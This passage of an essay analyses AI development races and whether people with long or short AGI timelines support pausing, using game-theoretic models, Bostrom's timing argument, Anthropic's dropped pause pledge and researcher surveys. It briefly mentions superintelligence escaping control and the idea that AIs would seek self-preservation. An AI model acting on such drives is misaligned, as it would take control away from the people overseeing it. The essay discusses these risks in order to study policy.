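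Later versions of the model give more hopeful results. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) gave a few teams many more connections than the rest, as in real industries. Unsafe development became less common in both short and long races, and they suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on a well-connected minority. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that in every case, voluntary agreements between pairs of teams, with penalties for breaking them, promote the behaviour that is best for the group.

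### What restraint pays in the meantime

A study for the research organisation RAND includes the timeline directly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that choose in every round between a normal and an accelerated pace. Let q be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let M be the extra income a country makes in the meantime if it alone accelerates, and G its expected gain from accelerating if AGI does arrive, after subtracting the cost of a possible catastrophe. Neither country wants to break an agreement to go slowly if

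M + G(1 − q)/q < 0

This has the same form as the loss from a narrow ban, with M in place of kb. Suppose M is 1 and G is −10, so that acceleration is profitable now but very harmful if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, the sum is −1.5 and the agreement holds. If the timeline is longer and the chance is only 5%, the sum is about +0.5, so each country would rather accelerate and the agreement breaks, even though AGI would be just as harmful.

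Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round among the things that make cooperation easier. Under their formula, a low chance helps only if going slowly also pays better in the meantime, so that M is negative. This could happen if rushed products led to accidents and lawsuits, but companies in a growing market usually expect to earn more by moving faster.

When AGI is distant, two countries can cooperate if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, as long as both do better by going slowly together than by accelerating together. A country might meet this condition even if it would gain by accelerating alone. However, the model assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about risks and timing, and that each would notice if the other accelerated.

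### Two states and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control and harms both.

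A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if the advantage is 1 and does as well as the winner if it is 0. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be much larger than 1, because losing control of superintelligence could be far worse than losing the race.

The variable σ (sigma) determines how closely the result follows the states' capabilities. If the frontrunner's lead is Δ and both states make the same choice, its chance of winning is

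1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A slight lead almost decides the race when σ is small, but chance matters more as σ grows. Racing while a rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by 4.5 when σ is 0.1, but by only 2.1 when σ is 0.2.

For two equally capable states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these minimum values of C:

| Winner's advantage | σ | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
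|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If C lies between the two values in a row, both states would be content with a mutual pause, but each would race if it expected the other to. Doubling σ halves the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 has about the same effect.

When one state is ahead, the laggard is the main obstacle to a pause. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the winner's advantage is 1 and C is 2. When σ is 0.1, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The laggard would pause only if C were at least 3.6. When σ is 0.2, that threshold falls to 1.6, so both states pause.

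In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner. They instead interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty encourages racing while moderate uncertainty widens the range in which a pause is rational. Their interpretation seems to favour the view that sceptics would readily agree to a pause. But the model has no dates, and a long timeline would raise σ only if it made today's lead less decisive. That would be true for the director, who thinks the important ideas are still missing, but not for someone who expects a long wait only because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

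The model also leaves out ordinary benefits, so a state that pauses gives up no revenue. If both states pause, one of them still ends up building superintelligence safely. The model therefore assumes that states lose little by pausing, and can't show that this would be true of a real pause.

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a simpler argument. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable when the chance of losing control is above 10%. Below that, each side would rather build regardless of what the other does. Here too, the outcome depends on beliefs about danger, and the argument doesn't consider when advanced AI will arrive.

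### Cheap to sign, no reason to sign

People who think the danger is far off may feel no urgency, so even agreements that would barely restrict them never get made. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time of the 2025 statement, didn't expect AGI any time soon, let alone superintelligence. Interpreted narrowly, the ban would have hardly affected him for years. According to thezvi, he still opposed it and called it a "Stop AI" letter. He evidently didn't expect the ban to stay narrow.

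Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years, so he isn't a sceptic of the same kind. But he told Wiblin that democratic governments are meant to react to problems rather than anticipate them. In the debate with Tegmark, he expected safety standards to develop gradually over the next decade or longer, as experience accumulated. He answered "Maybe" when Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence had arrived.

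A long timeline doesn't have to lead to this attitude. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, thinks they are nowhere near AGI but give society a chance to consider what a world with AGI would be like. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) also found no sign that companies or the government wanted significant regulation. Marcus worries about harm from current systems too, such as the spread of misinformation, which gives him a reason to want rules now whatever his timeline.

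Signing a ban can require little sacrifice and still offer almost no benefit, because a small h reduces both the value of the prize and the expected harm. If the developer with the fifty-year timeline is one of ten equal groups and she alone accepts a narrow ban, the harm she avoids exceeds the share of the prize she gives up by only about 0.03 a year, or 3% of her ordinary benefit. The effort of a few meetings with lawyers could outweigh that gain. Since doing nothing requires no effort, developers who decide separately would probably not sign.

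A ban that starts only if all ten groups sign is much better for her. She still gives up only her own tenth of the prize, worth 0.14 a year, but she removes the risk from all ten groups, worth 1.65. The difference is greater than her entire ordinary benefit, so she would gain even from a universal pause that stopped all her work. This result depends heavily on r, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If r is 1% instead of 10%, the gain falls back to about 0.03, and if it is zero she only loses. The gain also disappears if she is sure that advanced AI won't arrive for decades. A collective agreement can therefore attract people with long timelines who take the danger seriously and think an early arrival is possible, but it offers little to a sceptic who does neither.

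An agreement becomes harder to reach if the sceptic waits to see a reason to sign it. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, by which point it is hard to control. In the decision rule, moving the 50% date from fifty years away to five raises the yearly value of the prize, hV, from 1.4 to 12.9. By then the banned work may also have customers and large investments behind it.

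People who already see the danger will therefore probably have to push for an early agreement. Biologists warned against making mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, before anyone could make it. For AI, governments or large customers could make accepting a narrow ban a condition of doing business with them, so that refusing would mean losing their business. Public opinion might push them to do so. In polling by the statement's organisers, 64% of Americans agreed with its demand and 5% supported the status quo. A ban that takes effect only once AI reaches a specified capability would restrict the sceptic even less in the meantime, though she would still have to trust whoever decides when it has.

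## The view that those with short timelines are the ones who carry on

At the end of 2026, the companies closest to advanced AI were all still training more capable models. The people who run them expect advanced AI soon, and several also call it dangerous. By the reasoning in the table of three developers, these companies should be the first to stop.

On this third view, the main obstacle is people who believe advanced AI is near and dangerous but build it anyway, because they think somebody else would get there first or that its benefits are too large to delay. The laboratory director, who expects it to take thirty years, is a minor obstacle by comparison.

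At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was willing to support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask why two companies don't slow down when both would prefer to.

### If someone else would build it anyway

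In the decision rule, the developer with a five-year timeline stops because the expected harm outweighs his profits and his share of the prize. The rule assumes that if he doesn't build advanced AI, nobody else does. Suppose instead that there is a chance f that a rival would build it in his place, and a chance r′ that the rival's version causes a catastrophe. He then carries on if

b + h(V − rL + f r′L) > 0

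The new term is the harm that would happen even if he stopped. With the same numbers as before and an equally careful rival, he carries on once f is above about 10%. If he thinks the rival is less careful, with r′ at 15% against his own 10%, an f of 7% is enough.

When f is 1 and the rival is equally careful, the danger cancels out and only b + hV remains. His short timeline then becomes a reason to hurry rather than to stop, however dangerous he thinks the technology is.

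The argument is only as sound as his estimate of f. His rivals may be carrying on because they expect him to, in which case each of them is treating the others' behaviour as fixed. If he stopped, some of them might stop too. Several economists and philosophers have built models of strategy to work out whether they would.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

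A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad.

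Suppose first that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. However, it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en)

as long as µ is below en, and complete safety otherwise. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

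If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it. With a lead of Δ and an enmity of e, its safety level is Δ/e. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead therefore accepts an 80% risk of disaster, and a team whose rival is right behind it takes almost no precautions.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster when µ is 1, which means that a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions:

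| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its work is, so none is a sceptic. Five teams still run a risk of 80% or more if they dislike each other enough.

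More competitors don't always raise the risk. When capability matters far more than corner-cutting (µ = 10), enmity is 1, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner among five is seldom weak. The effect of information also varies. In a later model of races between states, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that rivals who learn about each other may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they discover they are close.

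The model has no dates, but its results on information are relevant to timelines. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. The director would say this is still true. A chief executive who expects advanced AI in two years and sees his models ranked against his competitors' every month believes he knows who is ahead. If such beliefs become more common as advanced AI approaches, the race moves from the no-information case, the safest in the table, towards the more dangerous ones.

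Lower enmity helps in every case. Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, in which firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. If every team pledges half of its winnings to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5. For five teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk drops from 83% to 67%, which is still high. Such a pledge costs very little to a firm that considers transformative AI a remote possibility, so people with long timelines might sign it too.

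Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. Nobody can stop partway, see that a rival has stopped, or respond.

### When two firms would both stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, allows all three. Two equally advanced firms improve their technology at the same steady speed, and each chooses only when to stop for good. In the basic version, each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While the more advanced firm is still improving its technology, there is a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they go on selling what they have built.

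A firm wants to continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises by about half with each year of progress. When the firms are level, developing further raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 a year, of which 0.3 comes from having a better product and 0.5 from taking its rival's customers. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years.

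The firms reach this stopping point because each knows that the other will see it stop and will then have no reason to go on alone. But by then there is a 78% chance that the disaster has already happened. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after 1.9 years, when the chance is 44%. The firms care only about profits, so both percentages would be lower if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

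This arrangement can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, because the firm that stops falls behind until the other notices. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a very dangerous technology, for which the hazard is 1 a year and the growth in profits from a firm's own progress is only 0.5. Firms could then race for ever if rivals took more than 15 years on average to notice a stop. Such long delays are hard to imagine between AI companies, because staff move between them and customers expect a new model every few months.

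Distrust does more damage. Each firm may suspect that its rival is what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops whatever happens. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 in the same example, racing until disaster strikes is worth about 1.2, and stopping while the rival never does is worth about 0.7. Suppose news of a stop takes two years on average:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain.
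- Between about 9% and 17%, they may both stop immediately or both race for ever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race until it saw a stop, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows.

Faster news can also make matters worse. If trust is at 8%, the firms can still stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. They have a reason to stop first only when news takes less than about seven months.

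The thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that racing is nearly worthless. A firm might therefore stop even if it thought its rival would probably never follow. But if both firms thought the hazard was below the growth in their profits, each would keep developing whatever the other did, and trust between them would not help.

### Slowing down behind a safety threshold

In September 2026, after Amodei had called for pacing, the same two economists published a model of it in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed. Safety research, which the firms don't control, raises a safety threshold at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold there is a risk, which stays the same or grows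 as that firm moves further above it. Both firms can see the threshold and each other's capability.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races and its rival's speed doesn't change, the gain is (1 − g)α, which is larger because the rival's progress doesn't speed up too. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a constant hazard, compares with these two gains.

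With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two thresholds for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing indefinitely, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, and although both firms would prefer pacing, neither can bring it about alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, but that is enough to deter it from slowing down. Above 1, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

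Faster safety research helps a good deal. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two numbers fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms hold back at a much smaller danger. Patience also helps, because the worst risks of racing come later.

Secrecy undermines pacing because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm could race for months before its rival noticed, and keep the resulting lead even after the rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for constant hazards implies that pacing can withstand a detection delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. They suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

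Pacing in this model also requires the leader to give up its lead. It waits while a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to trust a competitor to slow down once it had drawn level.

### What a shared estimate of the danger hides

Neither model includes a date for advanced AI or a belief about when it will arrive. Both firms know how the risk grows with capability, and in the second model they also agree on where the safety threshold is. They disagree only about whether the other firm would ever stop. This makes the models useful for testing the third view, because they show that firms can race to disaster even when none of them is a sceptic. Since neither model includes a sceptic, they can't show what one would do.

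Suppose that in the first model the second firm thinks the hazard is half as high as the first firm does, perhaps because it expects dangerous capabilities to arrive much later. If the first firm stops after three and a half years, the second carries on alone until about 4.4 years, which is another instance of the unilateralist's curse. By the first firm's estimate, the hazard would then be almost 50% higher than when that firm stopped.

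In the second model, the pacing rule is for firms to race whenever they are below the safety threshold. A developer with a long timeline may believe that today's systems are far below it. He could develop at full speed and be following the rule in good faith, but a rival who thinks the systems have already reached the threshold would believe he was breaking their agreement. If that agreement depended on a threat to race in response to any violation, it would collapse even though neither had meant to cheat.

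LeCun would also look like a "crazy type" to a firm that shared Amodei's fears, since he would carry on whatever it did. He has reasons for carrying on, but they don't change the firm's calculation. A leading firm that fears the technology may refuse to stop partly because it expects sceptics to continue, so the first and third views are harder to separate than they seem. How much this matters depends on how close behind the sceptics are.

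### Deaths during a delay

Some people would carry on even if all their rivals agreed to stop, because they think too many people would die during the wait. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the papers on races and on the unilateralist's curse, made the most detailed case for this in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as others often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

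In his simplest calculation, people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy if x is below 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

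This compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want a pause want to launch later and more safely, and Bostrom's next model covers that case. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of the people still alive would die during that year and lose their four-in-five chance of a very long life, so the gain and the loss would be about equal.

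The result depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is and how fast safety improves. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If the initial risk is 5% and falls at the same rate, it is best to launch at once. Launching at once is also best if the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, because waiting reduces it so little. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

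Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, it is best for developers to reach that point sooner than they otherwise would and then wait a few months or years. This gives a developer who fears the technology a reason to keep building for now and to oppose a pause that starts today, though it doesn't support racing all the way to release.

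The argument can also apply when timelines are long. Bostrom favours speeding up in some scenarios that begin with AGI as much as twenty years away, so the director could use the argument to defend her own work. But a long timeline also leaves more time for medicine to slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could make a much longer delay worthwhile. If people could confidently expect a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, waiting fifty years for safer AI might be sensible.

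The main criticism is that the calculation counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom's own earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. He says that he is leaving future people for later work, and that the paper doesn't settle which timeline would be best overall. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doesn't think these caveats are enough, because policymakers may act on the conclusions without them.

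Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom doesn't discuss. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, as Bostrom points out, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait for decades. A developer who launches early therefore makes this choice for billions of people whose interests differ.

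### Anthropic's promise to pause

Häggström also criticizes Amodei, whose January 2026 essay warned of misaligned AI, misuse and concentrated power but insisted on continuing development. In February, Anthropic changed its safety policy to match, dropping a commitment it had made in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did.

In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It argued that it would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. A developer who reasons this way puts f close to 1 and r′ above r. The argument is strong if several rivals are only months behind, as Anthropic's were, and none of them would slow down in response to a pause.

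But a public commitment can influence what rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm's willingness to stop depends on how likely it thinks the other is to stop. If a company promises to pause and its competitors believe it, stopping becomes less risky for them too. When Anthropic withdrew its promise, its competitors lost one of the few reasons they had to expect restraint from it. It is unclear whether any of them had ever relied on the promise.

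On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as part of their case. The signatories included Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In their newsletter, *AISN #86*, the organisers reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

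The signatures are weaker evidence of support for a pause than their number suggests, because some came from accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and may simply have thought Anthropic's warnings were hypocritical. The statement does show that people with very different opinions on AI saw the same conflict between what the company says about the danger and what it does.

### If the leaders stopped first

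If this view is right, persuading the director to stop would achieve very little at present. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm. Suppose that, of the ten groups, the six with short timelines would reach advanced AI in five years and the other four would need twenty. As long as the six keep building, advanced AI arrives in about five years whatever the four decide. The four groups' choice starts to matter only if the six stop, and even then only once the four have caught up to where the six left off.

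A leading developer that worries only about distant sceptics therefore has little justification for continuing. If the nearest group that would carry on is several years behind, the chance f that it builds advanced AI this year is close to zero, and the five-year developer in the decision rule should stop for now. The chance rises above 10% when a rival is only a few months behind, and in 2026 most of the developers that close to the front also expected advanced AI soon. An agreement among those few companies and the governments that could bind them would remove most of the immediate danger even if no sceptics signed it, and it would last until the sceptics caught up.

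People with long timelines can still affect the leaders before then by publishing methods or, like Krishnan in the White House, by opposing a ban that might make the leaders stop together.

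## Whether timelines predict support for slowing down

If most researchers reason like the laboratory director, those with long timelines should be less willing to slow down than those with short ones. But they could be more willing if narrow early agreements require them to give up little. A survey could test this by asking the same people when they expect advanced AI and how fast they would like it to develop, then comparing their answers. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for a large sample of AI researchers.

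### What surveys have asked

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they think is the largest such sample so far. They think that asking when AI will pass some threshold, or how likely a catastrophe is, hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, so they asked about attitudes instead. In response to an open question about what worries them most, only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Some of the other 97% may also take it seriously, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry more about misinformation.

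Surveys of expert panels tend to ask what people expect, including dates, rather than what they want. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round, the median expert put AGI at 2050, and 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The institute's summary doesn't include how fast they want AI to develop. An expert who expects great benefits might want AI developed quickly, or slowly so as not to lose them.

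*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) addresses restraint more directly. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. With only 25 people, the split is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Still, the interviews suggest that support for slowing down depends a good deal on the measure proposed, which is to be expected given the difference between a full pause and a narrow ban.

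People still rely on an October 2023 survey for researchers' own timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, takes its figure from that survey. The research group AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each. Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) responded, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate.

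These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, because they predate the coding agents that shortened many timelines at the end of 2025. But the survey also asked about pace. Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
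| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Of the respondents, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. But they were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which excludes the case relevant here, where some groups stop and others don't. A researcher could want the whole world to slow down and still keep working if only her competitors slowed down.

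### Why two averages can't settle it

Suppose a survey of 100 researchers finds that 40 have short timelines and the other 60 have long ones. It also finds that 40 of the 100 want slower progress. All three of the following made-up populations fit those totals:

| Population | Short timeline, want slower | Short timeline, don't | Long timeline, want slower | Long timeline, don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
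| A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| C | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |

In population A, 75% of those with short timelines want slower progress, compared with 17% of those with long ones, so the director is typical. In B, the figures are 10% and 60%, so the people to worry about are those who expect advanced AI soon. In C, both figures are 40%, so a researcher's timeline doesn't predict whether she wants slower progress. Someone who saw only the two totals couldn't tell these populations apart.

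Even the full table would leave out beliefs about danger. Suppose that in population A, 30 of the 40 people with short timelines think advanced AI is very dangerous, but only 10 of the 60 with long timelines do. If everyone who is worried wants slower progress and nobody else does, the result is row A, although timelines have no influence of their own. Persuading the other 50 long-timeline researchers that advanced AI was close would then not increase support for slowing down. A useful survey would therefore have to report each person's timeline, beliefs about danger and preferred pace, and preferably technical route.

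Some results from the 2023 survey hint that researchers who expect advanced AI sooner don't see it as more dangerous. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, the same as for those who had studied in North America, and they gave a higher chance of an extremely good one. Between 2022 and 2023, expected dates became much earlier, while the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If shorter timelines generally made researchers more afraid, that share would probably have risen. However, these results compare groups, so they have the same weakness as the two totals above.

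Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so someone could build the missing table for the people who were asked about both timing and preferred pace. It would be rough, because answers about timing depend heavily on wording. Half the respondents were asked for the year by which human-level machines would reach a certain probability, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The other half were asked for the probability by certain years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks made the date almost seventy years later. These wording effects could make a real link between timing and preferred pace look much weaker than it is. Comparing only people who saw the same version would remove part of this problem.

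### A small survey that came close

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Of these, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field also asked the same respondents when humanity should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible.

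How soon people wanted AGI was strongly related to how serious they thought the risks were. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

The link between "too far away" and preferred speed is less clear, because Field shows it only in a plot. Field says the "too far away" answer is highly correlated with other beliefs, but doesn't include it among the five statements singled out as having the strongest correlations, all of which concern danger or control. This is weak evidence that beliefs about danger matter more than beliefs about timing.

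The statement also measures timelines poorly, because it combines a forecast with an attitude. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 but wants to prepare now would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI in 2028.

The averages for each profession are still informative, since three of the statements roughly match the separate beliefs about timing, technical route and danger:

| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
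|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers took the more alarming side on all three, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". Because they tended to hold the three beliefs together, it is hard to tell which one made them want caution. People in industry were slightly less likely than academics to call AGI too distant, but more likely to call the risks overstated. However, the sample had at most about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme, where they may well have picked up all three beliefs together.

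Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people may learn such terms because they are already worried. Field also had respondents read short passages about AI, some of which were warnings from well-known authors, but their opinions barely changed.

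### Why people signed the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some early signatories whether they expected advanced AI soon and feared it. They emailed 143, heard from 37 and interviewed 21, including professors, company heads and retired academics on five continents.

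Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, neither expected nor hoped for one, and doubted that any other signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Many wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, and some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter had probably slowed companies down a little.

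A large majority also didn't share the fears of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. They were more concerned about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. A researcher who thinks today's AI products do harm would subtract that harm from b in the decision rule. It counts in full even if advanced AI is a century away.

Struckman and Kupiec don't give a timeline for any signatory, so nobody in the study clearly has a long one. Vardi comes closest. He said that "doomsday is not upon us", left open whether it would ever come, and wanted to deal with the dangers already present. But he was also one of three signatories who raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would slow down universities as well as companies. If Vardi has a long timeline, he is an exception to the view that researchers with long timelines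 would keep working after others stop.

Other signatories would have let the director keep working. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, wanted strong regulation of industry but thought it shouldn't hold back research. Perilli wanted OpenAI to let outsiders examine its data and training methods, but not to stop its work. James Koppel was worried about extinction and thought it wasn't safe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Judged by their signatures, all of them support a pause, but they would disagree about almost any actual ban.

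Struckman and Kupiec gave people without time for an interview a form with statements to rate from 1 to 5, including "AGI is likely to be achieved within a lifetime" and the claim that a moratorium is necessary. They published the answers to each statement separately. A table comparing each person's answers to these two statements would have directly tested whether timelines predict support for slowing down, though with a tiny sample. The sample included only people who had signed the letter, so the table couldn't have shown what sceptics who refused to sign were thinking.

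### A long argument that changed few minds

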